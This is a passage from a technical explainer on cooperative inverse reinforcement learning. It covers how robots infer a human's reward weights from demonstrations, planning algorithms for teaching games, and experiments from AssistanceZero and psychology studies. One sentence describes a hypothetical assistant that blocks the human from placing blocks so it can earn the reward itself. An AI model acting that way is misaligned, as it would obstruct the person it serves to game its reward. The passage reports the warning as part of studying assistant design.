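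A pragmatic robot also has the advantage of giving people control. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that it is more responsive than a literal robot, even if its model of people is wrong. In the 70-of-each game, it may misread a greedy human the first time, but she can get a different result by making something else.

Milli and Dragan suggest helping people become better teachers, and speculate that simpler robots may be easier to teach. Ease of teaching is a good reason to avoid robots whose inferences people can't follow, but it doesn't always favour a literal robot. In this game, the literal robot is impossible to teach, while the pragmatic robot follows a simple rule: make what the human makes, on a larger scale.

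### Robots that infer which human they face

A robot could consider both the possibility that the human is greedy and the possibility that they are teaching, instead of assuming one. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes a robot that has several models of how a person might pursue each goal. It averages over these models with equal weight when it updates its belief about the goal. It also looks for situations in which people with different goals would act differently, because the person's next action will then be informative about their goal.

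In the 70-of-each game, a robot that gave equal weight to greedy and teaching humans would estimate θ at 0.793 after seeing the human make two paperclips. That is above the 7/9 threshold, so the robot would make 90 more paperclips. This averaging accounts for the robot's uncertainty about which kind of human it faces, but doesn't reduce that uncertainty from one game to the next.

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) models rock-paper-scissors players who do learn about each other in this way. A player can favour certain moves, respond to an opponent who does so, respond to an opponent who expects that response, and so on. Adaptive players start out unsure how many of these steps their opponent takes and revise their estimate as they watch the opponent's choices.

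An office-supplies robot could keep a similar estimate of whether the human is teaching. If she made one item of each kind, the robot could be certain that she was teaching, because a greedy human never does that. Two items of the same kind are weaker evidence that she is greedy. In the 70-of-each game, a teaching human makes two of the same kind 46% of the time and a greedy human always does, so if the odds are even at the start, the probability that she is teaching falls to 31%. If θ is fixed, seeing her make the same pair again gives the robot no new evidence. If each game has a new θ, five games in a row without a mixed demonstration would lower the probability to about 2%.

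Other types of human may be worth considering besides greedy and teaching ones. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trains assistants to help a simulated human build structures. It trains one assistant with each of eight models of the human, then tests every assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with models of rational or nearly rational humans did worst. *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) warns against overestimating how deeply a human partner reasons, and suggests that people probably use shortcuts or think only one step ahead about what their partner is thinking.

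To teach in the office-supplies game, the human only has to reason one step ahead and predict what the robot will make in response. But her prediction depends on the robot's current policy. If the robot starts out interpreting her choices literally in the 70-of-each game and waits for evidence that she is teaching, her best response is to be greedy, so the robot will never see that evidence. The robot would have to start copying her first, losing an average of 2.50 per game until she noticed.

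## Teaching several weights over many steps

With one weight and three possible demonstrations, the human can find her best response by comparing three totals. Most tasks involve more than two things she cares about and take more than one action to demonstrate.

The reward itself extends easily. Suppose there are *n* features, which are measurable quantities such as the number of paperclips. The human gives each feature its own weight, so an outcome with amounts *f*₁ to *f*ₙ is worth

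θ₁*f*₁ + θ₂*f*₂ + … + θₙ*f*ₙ.

A list, or vector, of weights, one for each feature, replaces the single number θ. In the office-supplies game, the features are the two goods and the vector is (θ, 1 − θ). If a demonstration takes several steps, the path's feature counts are the total amounts of each feature along it. The reward is still linear in the weights, so a robot that has finished learning still needs only the mean of each weight.

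Searching for the best policies is much harder with several weights and many steps than in the office-supplies game, where the robot has 27 policies and the human only has to decide where to draw two boundaries. On a grid where she can move in four directions, ten moves give her 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible demonstrations. If the robot had just three possible outputs for each demonstration, the number of its policies would have about 500,000 digits. The human's policy must also specify a path for every combination of weights, and ten weights with ten possible values each have ten billion combinations.

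### Matching feature counts

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this search with a heuristic, a shortcut that usually gives a good answer but doesn't guarantee the best one. It is for a human who faces a literal robot, so only the human changes her policy.

It relies on a property of linear rewards: two ways of behaving that produce the same feature counts on average also earn the same reward on average, whatever the weights are. Many IRL algorithms use this property. They look for weights under which a person would, on average, produce the counts that the robot observed. The human can work backwards from this. If she shows the robot the counts it would expect from someone with her weights, it should infer her weights, or others that lead to the same behaviour. Her rule is to choose the path τ with the highest value of

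φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

Here φ(τ) is the list of feature counts for the path, and φ(τ)·θ is the reward she earns by following it. The target, φ_θ, is the list of average counts the robot would expect from someone with weights θ. The squared distance between the two lists is the sum of the squared differences for each feature. η determines how much reward she will give up to get closer to the target, and at η = 0 she is greedy.

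The distance stands in for the robot's regret. Computing the regret for every possible path would take too long, because the human would have to work out what the robot would infer from each one and what it would then do. She may also be unable to match the target with a single path, because the target is an average over many paths.

Both problems appear if the human uses this rule in the office-supplies game. Suppose θ is 0.9 and the robot expects her to choose with a rationality parameter β of 1. The target is then 1.48 paperclips and 0.52 staples. No demonstration matches this exactly, but making one of each comes slightly closer than making two paperclips. A human who cared only about the match would therefore make one of each, and the robot would respond by making 50 of each, worth 50 to her. If she had made two paperclips, the robot would have made 90 more, worth 81 to her.

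The rule works well here if η is small. When η is about 0.064, she makes one of each exactly when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, which is her best response. When η is 1, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 0.22 and 0.78, and her average total is about 64.5, less than the 69 she would get by being greedy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues choose η before the game begins by cross-validation, testing several values on practice cases and keeping the one that works best.

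### A robot that learns a map

The heuristic was tested on a simulated navigation task. In the first half of the game, the human steers the robot around a grid, starting in the middle, while it learns. The robot then starts from a random square and steers itself. Each feature is strongest at its centre on the map and fades with distance. Both players know where the centres are, but only the human knows the features' weights. Each weight is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, so a centre can attract or repel her.

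One example map has two areas of high reward. A greedy human drives straight to the better area and stays there, so the robot learns little beyond where the reward is highest. A teaching human visits both areas, so the robot's estimate of the whole map is much closer to the truth. This helps a robot that may start nearer to the lesser area than to the better one.

In the full experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sampled 500 sets of weights for maps with 3 features and for maps with 10, and tested each set with both kinds of human. The robot used maximum-entropy IRL, which applies the noisy-choice model to whole paths. Hadfield-Menell gives the average results in his thesis, where lower numbers are better.

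| Measure | 3 features, greedy | 3 features, teaching | 10 features, greedy | 10 features, teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Difference between the paths predicted by the inferred and the true weights (KL divergence) | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Distance between the inferred and the true reward maps | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

Teaching removed 98% of the regret with three features and 73% with ten, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that three features are easier to teach. With ten, teaching brought the robot's reward map only 13% closer to the human's, yet it removed most of the regret. As in the office-supplies game, the robot can be wrong about much of what the human values and still do nearly the right thing.

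The gain from teaching is also far larger than in the office-supplies game, because a greedy path on the map shows the robot only one good place, and the robot has to guess about the rest.

The result looks better than it would be in practice for two reasons. The regret leaves out what the human gives up by taking a detour to teach, and the human is a program that has access to the robot's algorithm and can calculate the target counts exactly.

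### Why the robot should expect some mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also varied how rational the robot expected the human to be while she kept teaching, and found that regret was lowest at intermediate values. The simulated human always picks the best path according to her rule, so the robot did better when it wrongly expected her to make some mistakes.

Their explanation is that the robot can tell two sets of weights apart only if it expects different feature counts from them. If it thinks the human moves at random, it expects the same counts whatever she wants, so it learns nothing from her path. If it thinks she is perfectly rational, it expects only the best path, and it can't distinguish between the many sets of weights that share that path. If it assumes her choices are moderately noisy, it expects her to visit the second-best area sometimes, and more often the better that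 area is. She can then show how good the area is by how long she spends there.

The same thing happens in the smaller office-supplies game. When β is 0, the target is one paperclip and one staple for every θ, and the robot learns nothing from any demonstration. When β is 100, the target is almost exactly the greedy demonstration unless θ is very close to one half. Under the heuristic, the human then makes one of each only if θ is within about 0.004 of one half, however large η is. When β is 1, the target changes gradually with θ, and the heuristic gives the human's best response if η is chosen suitably.

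The robot's assumption about noise therefore both allows for the human's mistakes and determines how many different things she can communicate through her path. A designer who tuned β only to fit the mistakes of people who weren't teaching might choose a value that makes the robot hard to teach.

### Planning for both players at once

With the heuristic, the robot still interprets the human's actions literally. To find the best pair of policies, a planner has to choose both together. This is hard when the two players have private information, because each has to consider what the other has seen and believes, including what the other believes about the first player's beliefs. General algorithms for this problem take doubly exponential time, meaning that the time grows like an exponential of an exponential.

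CIRL games are easier to solve because the only private information is θ, which the human learns at the start. Both players see everything that happens afterwards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the two-player game into a planning problem for one decision-maker, following a method that Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis published in 2013.

The method introduces an imaginary coordinator that sees everything both players can see but doesn't know θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a decision rule, which is a table listing an action for every possible θ. The human looks up her θ in the table and takes the action listed there. The coordinator sees her action and updates its probabilities for θ.

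The coordinator can reproduce any pair of policies the players might follow. The players can also follow any plan the coordinator might make, because each of them can work out the coordinator's next instruction. The coordinator's best plan therefore gives the players their best pair of policies. The coordinator's task is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of a single decision-maker who cannot see part of the state, which here is θ.

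The reduction also shows why the robot can act on its belief without remembering the history that led to it. In a POMDP, the best action depends on the past only through the probabilities the decision-maker now assigns to the possible states. The robot has seen everything the coordinator has, so it can hold the same belief. There is therefore an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's action depends only on the visible state and its belief, and the human's action depends on the visible state, the robot's belief and θ.

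This makes teaching over many steps simpler, because the human only needs to know what the robot believes now and doesn't have to remember everything she has shown it. She would have to infer that belief from what the robot does.

The coordinator is a device for calculation, and no coordinator tells a real user what to do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that programming both players with an agreed policy is clearly infeasible, but suggest that the solutions could help train people to be better teachers. A solution also does not determine how the players settle on one of several equilibria.

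### Removing the exponential growth in actions

The coordinator has far more options than either player, because it must choose among all possible decision rules. If the human has *a* actions and θ has *k* possible values, there are *aᵏ* rules. In Malik and colleagues' sandwich-or-soup example, each player has four actions and there are two recipes, so there are 4² = 16 rules. Pairing each rule with each of the four robot actions gives the coordinator 64 options. (Hadfield-Menell prints 32, but his formula gives 64.) With ten recipes, the coordinator would have about 4.2 million options. If θ could take 100 values in the office-supplies game, the human would have 3¹⁰⁰ rules, a 48-digit number.

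Yet finding the human's best response in that game took only a comparison of three totals. Once the robot's policy is fixed, a human with θ = 0.49 can choose her demonstration without considering what a human with θ = 0.7 would do. With 100 possible values of θ, each robot policy therefore requires 300 totals, and all 27 policies require only 8,100.

Malik and colleagues apply the same idea to games with many steps. Algorithms for POMDPs usually work backwards from the final step. These algorithms consider plans for the robot, each of which specifies what to do now and how to respond to whatever the human does next. For every plan, they store a list of values, one for each combination of world state and θ. The robot has to average over this list because it doesn't know θ. The human knows θ, so she can use the entry that applies to her to work out exactly what value each of her actions will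 lead to.

The algorithm can therefore calculate her best action as it goes along, without listing the decision rules. It modifies the usual calculation (the Bellman update) to take the maximum over her actions instead of averaging over what a human with a fixed policy would do. Malik and colleagues prove that the result is still optimal and that each step takes less time and memory by a factor of *aᵏ*. A noisy choice can also replace the maximum, provided the human's probabilities depend on the values of her actions. This lets the planner allow for a human who makes mistakes but still takes the robot's response into account.

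They timed both methods on cooking games with two ingredients.

| Possible recipes | Standard method | Modified method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.45 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | Ran out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
| 6 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

The modified method was about 60 times faster than the standard method with two recipes and 3,500 times faster with three. Adding the third recipe made the standard method 89 times slower, but increased the modified method's time by only about half.

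Extra ingredients make the problem harder to solve than extra recipes do because they give both players more actions, and the modified method still has to evaluate the robot's responses to all of them. With three ingredients, the modified method took five seconds, while the standard method found no solution in two hours.

For larger games, Malik and colleagues made the same change to two approximate algorithms. One of them, point-based value iteration, considers only a sample of the beliefs the robot might hold. Given an hour of computing time, the standard version earned no reward with five ingredients. The modified version reached the maximum value, 0.9025, with five, six and seven ingredients. (The maximum is probably below 1 because rewards shrink by 5% at each step.) With four recipes, the modified version reached 0.679, compared with 0.451 for the standard version.

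The other algorithm, POMCP, estimates values by simulating possible continuations of the game. With four ingredients, four recipes and 30,000 simulations, the modified version averaged 0.631 and the standard one 0.429. FV-POMCP, an existing method for several players who can see each other's actions, averaged 0.511. The results varied considerably from run to run, so the ranking is less certain than the speed-ups in the table.

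Another test used a game in which a scientist and a Mars rover take turns steering the rover to rocks. Only the scientist knows how valuable each type of rock is. On a 5 × 5 grid with four rocks, the modified method found the optimal policy within two hours when each player could take two steps at a time. The other two methods ran out of memory.

These are large gains for a planner, but the games are still small in the number of goals the human might have. One of the cooking games had about ten billion states, but none had more than a handful of possible recipes. A robot learning ten continuous weights, as in the navigation task, would first have to replace them with a manageable number of possible combinations.

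### Cooking with a human who makes mistakes

A year earlier, Fisac and colleagues had found a way to plan for a human who teaches the robot but chooses her actions with some randomness. She chooses using a softmax over the expected total reward of each action, which takes into account what the robot will do later. This makes the problem circular, because the value of her action depends on what the robot will infer from it, and that inference depends on how likely she is to take the action, which depends on its value. The algorithm works backward through the steps, and at each one it looks for a fixed point, a set of values and inferences that are consistent with each other.

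The cooking game has spinach, which can be chopped; tomatoes, which can be chopped and then puréed; and bread, which can be sliced and then toasted. Either player can chop or slice, but only the robot can purée or toast. Soup needs puréed tomatoes and toasted bread, while salad needs chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. The human cannot make either dish alone, so she depends on the robot correctly guessing which one she wants.

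In one example with these two dishes, the human wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. On her second turn, she waits. A literal robot assumes she acts as if it already knew her goal, so her waiting doesn't rule out salad. A pragmatic robot reasons that if she wanted salad, she would have chopped the spinach to show it, so she must want soup. Her actions are the same in both cases, but only the pragmatic robot makes the right meal.

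This example affects how to read the results for the game with four recipes, in which the teaching pair did far better than the greedy pair. The two pairs differ both in how the human acts and in how the robot interprets her, so the comparison shows the combined gain from both changes but not how much of it comes from her teaching.

### When the human departs from the assumed strategy

Malik and colleagues used their own cooking game, with three ingredients and four recipes, to vary the robot's model of the human separately from the human's actual behavior. They trained four robots, each with a different model, and paired each robot with four kinds of simulated human. Hadfield-Menell later included the experiment in his thesis as a test of how robust teaching is. The figures are the proportions of meals prepared correctly.

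| Human's actual behaviour | Pragmatic robot, expects no mistakes | Pragmatic robot, expects mistakes | Literal robot, expects no mistakes | Literal robot, expects mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching, no mistakes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Teaching, some mistakes | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Greedy, no mistakes | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Greedy, some mistakes | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

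In this game, the human's behaviour matters much more than the robot's interpretation. Every robot does better with a teaching human than with a greedy one. If the human teaches, a literal robot that expects no mistakes does as well as either pragmatic robot. The teaching human starts by preparing ingredients that suit only her recipe, and presumably even a literal robot can draw the right conclusion from that. In the soup-and-salad example, she had no action that a literal robot would understand.

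The literal robot that expects mistakes is the only one that learns poorly from a human who is teaching. It probably treats her informative actions as possible mistakes and so learns too little from them. Expecting some noise helped the robot learn in the navigation task, but a designer can't assume that it always will.

Mistakes also lower the success rate less when the human teaches. Averaged over the four robots, it falls from 94% to 91% with a teaching human, but from 70% to 41% with a greedy one. As in the office-supplies game, part of this difference may come from the softmax, which makes a teaching human more careful because she considers the harm of misleading the robot.

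Small differences in the table are weak evidence that one robot is better than another. For example, when the human is greedy and makes no mistakes, the robot trained for exactly that human succeeds 70% of the time and a pragmatic robot 74%. A true best response to that human can't earn less reward than another policy, so this gap must come from chance, approximate planning, or the robots' preference for finishing early.

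A follow-up used ten versions of each kind of human, with several levels and types of noise. Half of them also received a small reward for waiting, which biased them towards it. This bias makes the test demanding, because waiting can be a signal in these games and a human who waits out of habit sends it by accident. The teaching humans still did much better.

### Building a house the assistant cannot see

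*AssistanceZero* studies a problem with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, rather than a few recipes. A human and an assistant build a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, and only the human can see the plan. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each either empty or holding one of nine types of block. The players share a reward of 1 for every block either correctly places or removes, and lose 1 for every mistake. Here θ is the whole plan, but the assistant never has to know all of it at once. It can dig out a foundation after watching the human mark the outline, and leave the decorations to her.

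No exact planner could list this many goals, so the researchers fixed a model of the human and trained a neural network to be the assistant's best response to it. They first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the assistant's policy directly from the rewards it receives. The assistant learned to do almost nothing, because nearly every block it placed early in training was wrong and the strongest signal in the rewards was to stop building. Even after several improvements, it built only 7% of the house.

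One of these improvements was to reward the assistant only for its own blocks, but the researchers warn that this could be dangerous. Such an assistant might stop the human from placing blocks so that it could place them itself. An assistant that shares the human's reward has no reason to do this.

AssistanceZero, the algorithm that worked, separates guessing the plan from acting on the guess. Its network predicts which block belongs at each position and what the human will do next. The algorithm then chooses an action by using these predictions to simulate the results of different actions, much as AlphaZero does in chess. With the same model of the human, this assistant built 27% of the house. The human needed 158 actions instead of 200, and the pair completed 80% of the plan, compared with 71% for the human alone.

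The researchers then compared different models of the human. Those that only maximised reward were far too efficient. One finished 99% of a house in ten minutes, while real people finished 80%. Models trained to imitate recordings of five people predicted individual actions well, but small errors accumulated and they finished at most 41%. The best model, piKL, starts from what the imitation model would do and searches for actions that also earn reward. It finished 75% in the same time and predicted people's actions almost as well as the best imitation model.

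Most of the comparison with other training methods used this model. One of the other assistants was a network that predicted the human's next action and took it for her when it was confident, much as a coding assistant completes a line of code. The other started from the same network and then learned to imitate a human expert helping someone build, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

| Assistant | House completed | Human's actions | Built by the assistant |
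|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the human | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert assistant (SFT) | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The advantage over SFT is large, but the SFT assistant had little to imitate, because the expert helped in only half of the 18 building sessions the researchers recorded. The result is therefore better evidence about learning from few examples than about how well imitation would work with many. The researchers didn't test full reinforcement learning from human feedback, because they saw no sensible way to ask people to judge single moves, such as a step to the left.

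In a study with real people, each participant built the same house five times: once for practice and then, in random order, alone, with the SFT assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the SFT assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They placed and removed significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than they did alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, after it built a wall one block too high and the person removed one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

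A greedy human would also make this correction, even though it resembles teaching. Removing a wrong block earns her a reward immediately, so she gives up nothing to inform the assistant. The simulated human used in training doesn't plan to teach either. The researchers fix her policy before they train the assistant as a best response to it, so she can't adapt it to the way this assistant learns.

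The formal definition of her policy also leaves out the robot's belief, making the policy depend only on the state of the world and the goal. *AssistanceZero* cites the 2016 CIRL paper for the claim that some optimal human policy has this form, but the policy in the 2016 result also depends on the robot's belief. Leaving the belief out makes no difference in the office-supplies game, where the robot always has the same belief when the human acts. Over many steps, though, she would need to know what the assistant has already understood, so that she could stop explaining one part of the house and start on another.

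In practice, the simulated human may teach a little. The imitation models can use the game's history, and half of the recordings show people working with an expert assistant. If these people acted partly to inform the expert, the models may have learned to do so too. The experiments don't measure this because they never compare an assistant trained with a teaching human to one trained with a greedy human.

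The researchers propose training language-model assistants in this way next, and the same gap would matter there. The human's messages and the assistant's replies would be the actions, and a task description hidden from the assistant would replace the house plan. A second language model would play the human, so whether the assistant learned to recognise teaching would depend on whether that model taught as people do.

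## Whether people teach this way and have one fixed weight to teach

The office-supplies game assumes that the human chooses her two items with the robot's reply in mind, knows θ exactly, values each further paperclip as much as the last, and can't tell the robot directly what she wants. Any of these assumptions could be false for real people, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

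### Choosing examples for a learner

Psychologists have tested fairly thoroughly whether people choose different examples when someone will learn from them. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, had students play a game in which a teacher sees a rectangle on a board and marks points to help a learner who can't see it. The board shows whether each point is inside or outside the rectangle. Any point inside is a true example, but two points in opposite corners nearly determine the rectangle, while two in the middle fit many different rectangles.

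The 18 teachers mostly chose their points well. When they marked two points, 87% of the points inside the rectangle were in its corners and 97% of the points outside were close to its edge, adjusted for the size of each area. Random points would have given 50% and 33%.

Another 28 people looked at 27 cards, each with a line on it, and picked three to teach someone how long the lines tend to be. Nearly half picked one short, one medium and one long line. By the experimenters' definition of these lengths, three cards drawn at random would include one of each about 18% of the time.

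In a follow-up, 84 other people saw three of the cards and rated how likely new lines were to belong to the same set. The experimenters told some of them that a teacher had chosen the cards and others that the cards were a random sample, whether or not this was true. People who believed a teacher had chosen the cards kept closer to the lengths they had seen, which is how a pragmatic robot would interpret the examples.

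Learners did this less reliably in the other experiments. When learners in the rectangle game saw one point inside the rectangle and one outside, those who had already taught tended to guess a rectangle with the inside point in a corner, as the model predicts, while those who had not taught did the opposite. In a third game, 86 students taught or learned which of three variables caused which. The teachers' choices correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 to 0.97, but when the evidence was surprising, only learners who had taught first used the teacher's likely intentions to interpret it. The rectangle game also can't show how much learners gain, because a program generated the points they saw and there was no true rectangle to compare with their guesses.

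People's teaching examples may also depend on each other. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) studied people teaching regular expressions (rules for matching strings of text) by giving strings that do or don't match. The helpful examples came in clusters, which can make learning much easier. A robot that multiplies the likelihoods of successive demonstrations, as if each were chosen independently, would miss this structure.

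### Doing a task and showing it

A robot usually has to learn from what someone does rather than from examples chosen to teach it. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues had some people carry out a task on a grid and others show it to a partner. In one experiment, 59 people moved to one of three possible goals. Some routes made the goal clear early, while others fit two goals almost until the end. People showing the task took the clearer route an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for those only doing it. The people showing the task also swerved more often on the way to the third goal, although the paper's model predicted no difference there.

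Their other experiment used coloured tiles that were either safe or carried a penalty, and Milli and Dragan later took their human demonstrations from it. People who were showing visited more kinds of safe tile and went back and forth between them, returning to a square 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for people who were doing the task. A standard IRL algorithm recovered the true rewards better from the paths of people who were showing, as we would expect from CIRL theory when a human teaches a literal robot.

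But players lost no points for detours over safe tiles, and the two groups won about the same number of points. In the office-supplies game, a human with θ = 0.49 has to give something up to teach, even if it is only 0.02. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) came closer to this with a game in which players could lose points by teaching. Eighty players walked to a goal worth 50 points. They lost 1 point for each step and 10 for each red tile they landed on. Green tiles carried them over the next tile three times out of four in some rounds and once in four in others. Players who were showing had a partner who had to work out which kind of round it was, and they won 50 points if the partner was right and lost 50 if the partner was wrong.

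These players made about 0.7 more jumps per round, and the odds that a jump risked a red tile were about 2.7 times as high. A risky jump is informative because someone who tries to clear a red tile presumably expects to succeed. With a strong green tile, the jump fails a quarter of the time, so taking the risk loses 2.5 points on average. The risk is worth taking if it makes the partner at least 2.5 percentage points more likely to answer correctly. People therefore accept a loss to teach, at least when the loss is small and a lot depends on the lesson. Giving the mixed demonstration also means accepting a small loss to teach.

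Ho and colleagues also had other people watch the recordings, to measure how much learners gained. In the tile game, watching a player who was showing multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by about 1.5. In the jumping game, which had 320 observers, it more than doubled them. Telling observers that the player was trying to teach multiplied the odds by only 1.14 in the tile game and had no detectable effect in the jumping game. Most of the benefit came from the change in the demonstrator's behaviour, as it did in Malik and colleagues' simulated kitchen.

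Knowing that someone is teaching seems to matter more to young children. Ho and colleagues reanalyse an experiment by Butler and Markman in which an adult, while tidying up, put a magnetic block on some paperclips, which stuck to it. The children then got similar blocks that weren't magnetic. Four-year-olds tried harder to pick up paperclips with them if the adult had first said "Look, watch this" than if the adult had silently put the block there or seemed to drop it. A person could give a robot a similar cue, so it would have to guess less about whether she is teaching.

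None of these tasks involves a trade-off between two goods. A tile is either safe or dangerous and a jump is either strong or weak, whereas a robot's estimate of θ can be slightly wrong and the robot can still make the right thing. The rewards for teaching are also so large that the experiments can't show whether people know when to stop. This matters in the office-supplies game, where teaching too much is worse than not teaching at all.

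The 2016 model of showing gives some reason to worry about this. In that model, a teacher favours the demonstration that gives a literal observer the most confidence in the truth. If the human always follows this rule and the robot expects a rationality parameter β of 1, she makes one paperclip and one staple when θ is between 0.425 and 0.575, and gains 0.23 over the greedy demonstration, out of a possible 0.27. If the robot expects β = 3, she makes one of each when θ is between 0.369 and 0.631, and earns 0.27 less than she would by being greedy. A robot that expects β = 3 expects to see one of each less often, so it treats that demonstration as stronger evidence that θ is near the middle. One of each is therefore the most informative choice for more values of θ, although the robot still has only three outputs to choose from. The 2020 model lets the demonstrator weigh the observer's beliefs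 against her own reward, which could keep her from giving up too much reward to be informative. How people would strike that balance with paperclips and staples is an open question.

### A human who is still finding out what she likes

People may not know their own weight, θ. Because the reward is linear in θ, a human who is unsure of θ should act as if it were equal to her average estimate, just as the robot does. If she has no idea what θ is, she should make one of each. A literal robot will wrongly conclude that she is indifferent and make 50 of each, but that is still the best output given what the two of them know. The total is worth 51 whatever θ turns out to be. If she makes two paperclips on a whim instead, the robot adds 90 more, and the total is worth 46 on average.

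Over a longer period, she can find out what she likes, and the robot can help. Hadfield-Menell gives the example of someone who drinks either coffee or tea every morning. One is worth 1 to her and the other 0, but she doesn't yet know which is which. Making the drink herself reduces her reward by 0.1. A robot that assumes she already knows which she likes watches her on the first day and makes the same drink every day after that. Since her first choice was a guess, she gets 0.5 a day on average, less than the 0.9 she could get without the robot once she knew which drink she liked. A better robot makes the drink on the first day, so that she learns which she likes, and watches what she makes on the second. From then on, it can make the drink she likes, and she gets 1 a day.

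In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study this problem more generally, using the game in which the human suggests options and only she sees whether the robot's picks succeed. A multi-armed bandit is a task in which a player repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the rewards. Hadfield-Menell reports results for four options and 50 rounds, where each pick earns a reward of 1 or 0. The table shows how much the total reward changes when a robot joins the human.

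| How the human chooses | Robot knows how she learns | Robot thinks she already knows what is best |
|---|---|---|
| Option with the best record, but a random one 10% of the time | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Same option after a success, another after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each option as often as it is likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Options that might turn out very good, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
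| A near-optimal strategy for learning alone | −0.71 | −1.50 |

In four of the five cases, learners do worse with a robot that mistakes them for experts than with no robot. The near-optimal learner does worse with either robot, because there is little to improve and the robots' trained policies weren't perfect.

The human who stays with an option after a success and switches after a failure learns poorly on her own, since she abandons a good option after one failure. But a robot that understands her rule knows as much as she does and can do the learning itself. Together they lose 3.5 compared with always picking the best option, while the best learner without help loses 3.2. Chan and colleagues emphasise that the people who do best alone are not always the easiest to help.

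The human doesn't have to suggest options she likes. She could use one option to report a success and another to report a failure, and the robot could still learn as fast as possible. But if the robot swaps the two meanings, it can do arbitrarily badly, as it can when it misreads the stay-or-switch rule.

Hadfield-Menell also describes a slower arrangement that avoids this risk. The human only has to suggest the option with the best record more often than any other. The robot tries every option now and then, so that she learns about them all, and otherwise picks the one she has suggested most often. He proves that the pair will eventually pick the best option nearly all the time, whatever else her strategy involves, but this may take arbitrarily long.

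The one-shot office-supplies game doesn't allow such experiments. Letting the robot first make a small sample for the human to try would help her if she doesn't know θ, but waste her time if she does.

A human who is unsure of θ may also care about risk. Suppose she thinks θ is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9. If she makes two paperclips and the robot copies her, she gets 55.2 on average, but only 27.6 if θ is 0.3. A cautious person might prefer the certain 51 from making one of each good, and the robot would again conclude that she is indifferent. Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, report that a robot with a model of the human's risk aversion can correct for it and raise the pair's reward. They let the robot observe the rewards, which it can't do in the original version.

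### When each further item is worth less

The office-supplies game values the ninetieth paperclip as highly as the first. For many goods, a person who already has plenty gets less from one more. Suppose instead that the value of a batch grows with the square root of each quantity, so that *p* paperclips and *q* staples are worth

θ√*p* + (1 − θ)√*q*.

Two paperclips are then worth 1.414θ to the human, and one of each is still worth 1. A greedy human therefore makes one of each whenever θ is between 0.293 and 0.707, which is 41% of all values. She does this because she gets more value from a mix, not to teach the robot, and she may be far from indifferent between the two goods.

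When the human makes one of each, a literal robot that assumes linear rewards concludes that θ is 0.5. Its next action is still usually right. To the human, 90 paperclips from the robot are worth 9.49θ and 50 of each are worth 7.07, so she prefers 50 of each until θ reaches 0.745. The results for θ above one half are below, and those for the lower half mirror them.

| θ | Greedy human makes | Robot makes | Best output |
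|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.707 | One of each | 50 of each | 50 of each |
| 0.707 to 0.745 | Two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 50 of each |
| 0.745 to 1 | Two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 90 paperclips |

The robot makes the wrong items for about 8% of θ values, compared with 11% when it works with a greedy human in the original game, where its assumption about rewards is correct. Its mistakes never reduce the value of its items by more than about 5%. It does well despite its wrong assumption because diminishing value affects the human's two items in much the same way as the robot's large batch. A teaching human would extend the mixed demonstration to θ = 0.740, and the robot would then make the wrong items for only 1% of values.

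The robot's mistaken belief can do more damage in a later decision. Suppose a human with θ = 0.7 makes one of each, and the robot later has to choose between giving her 10 paperclips and 12 staples. It believes she values the two goods equally, so it gives her the staples because there are more of them. They are worth 1.04 to her, while the paperclips would have been worth 2.21.

If the value of a batch depends on what the human already owns, no single linear weight describes her choices. With 100 paperclips and 4 staples in her drawer, the human with θ = 0.7 gains 0.035 from another paperclip and 0.071 from another staple, so she would pick the staple, as if her weight on paperclips were 0.33. Once she had enough staples, she would prefer paperclips again. A robot that saw both choices and assumed a fixed linear weight might conclude that she was careless or had changed her mind.

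A designer who knows how value diminishes can correct for it by using the square roots of the quantities as features. The reward is still linear in θ, so the robot can still choose an output using only the mean of its posterior. But the robot can't learn the right features from a single mixed demonstration. A human might make one of each because she is indifferent, is teaching, doesn't know what she wants or likes variety. In this game, the robot should respond to all four by making 50 of each, but in almost any other task it would need to know which reason she had.

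### Asking instead of watching

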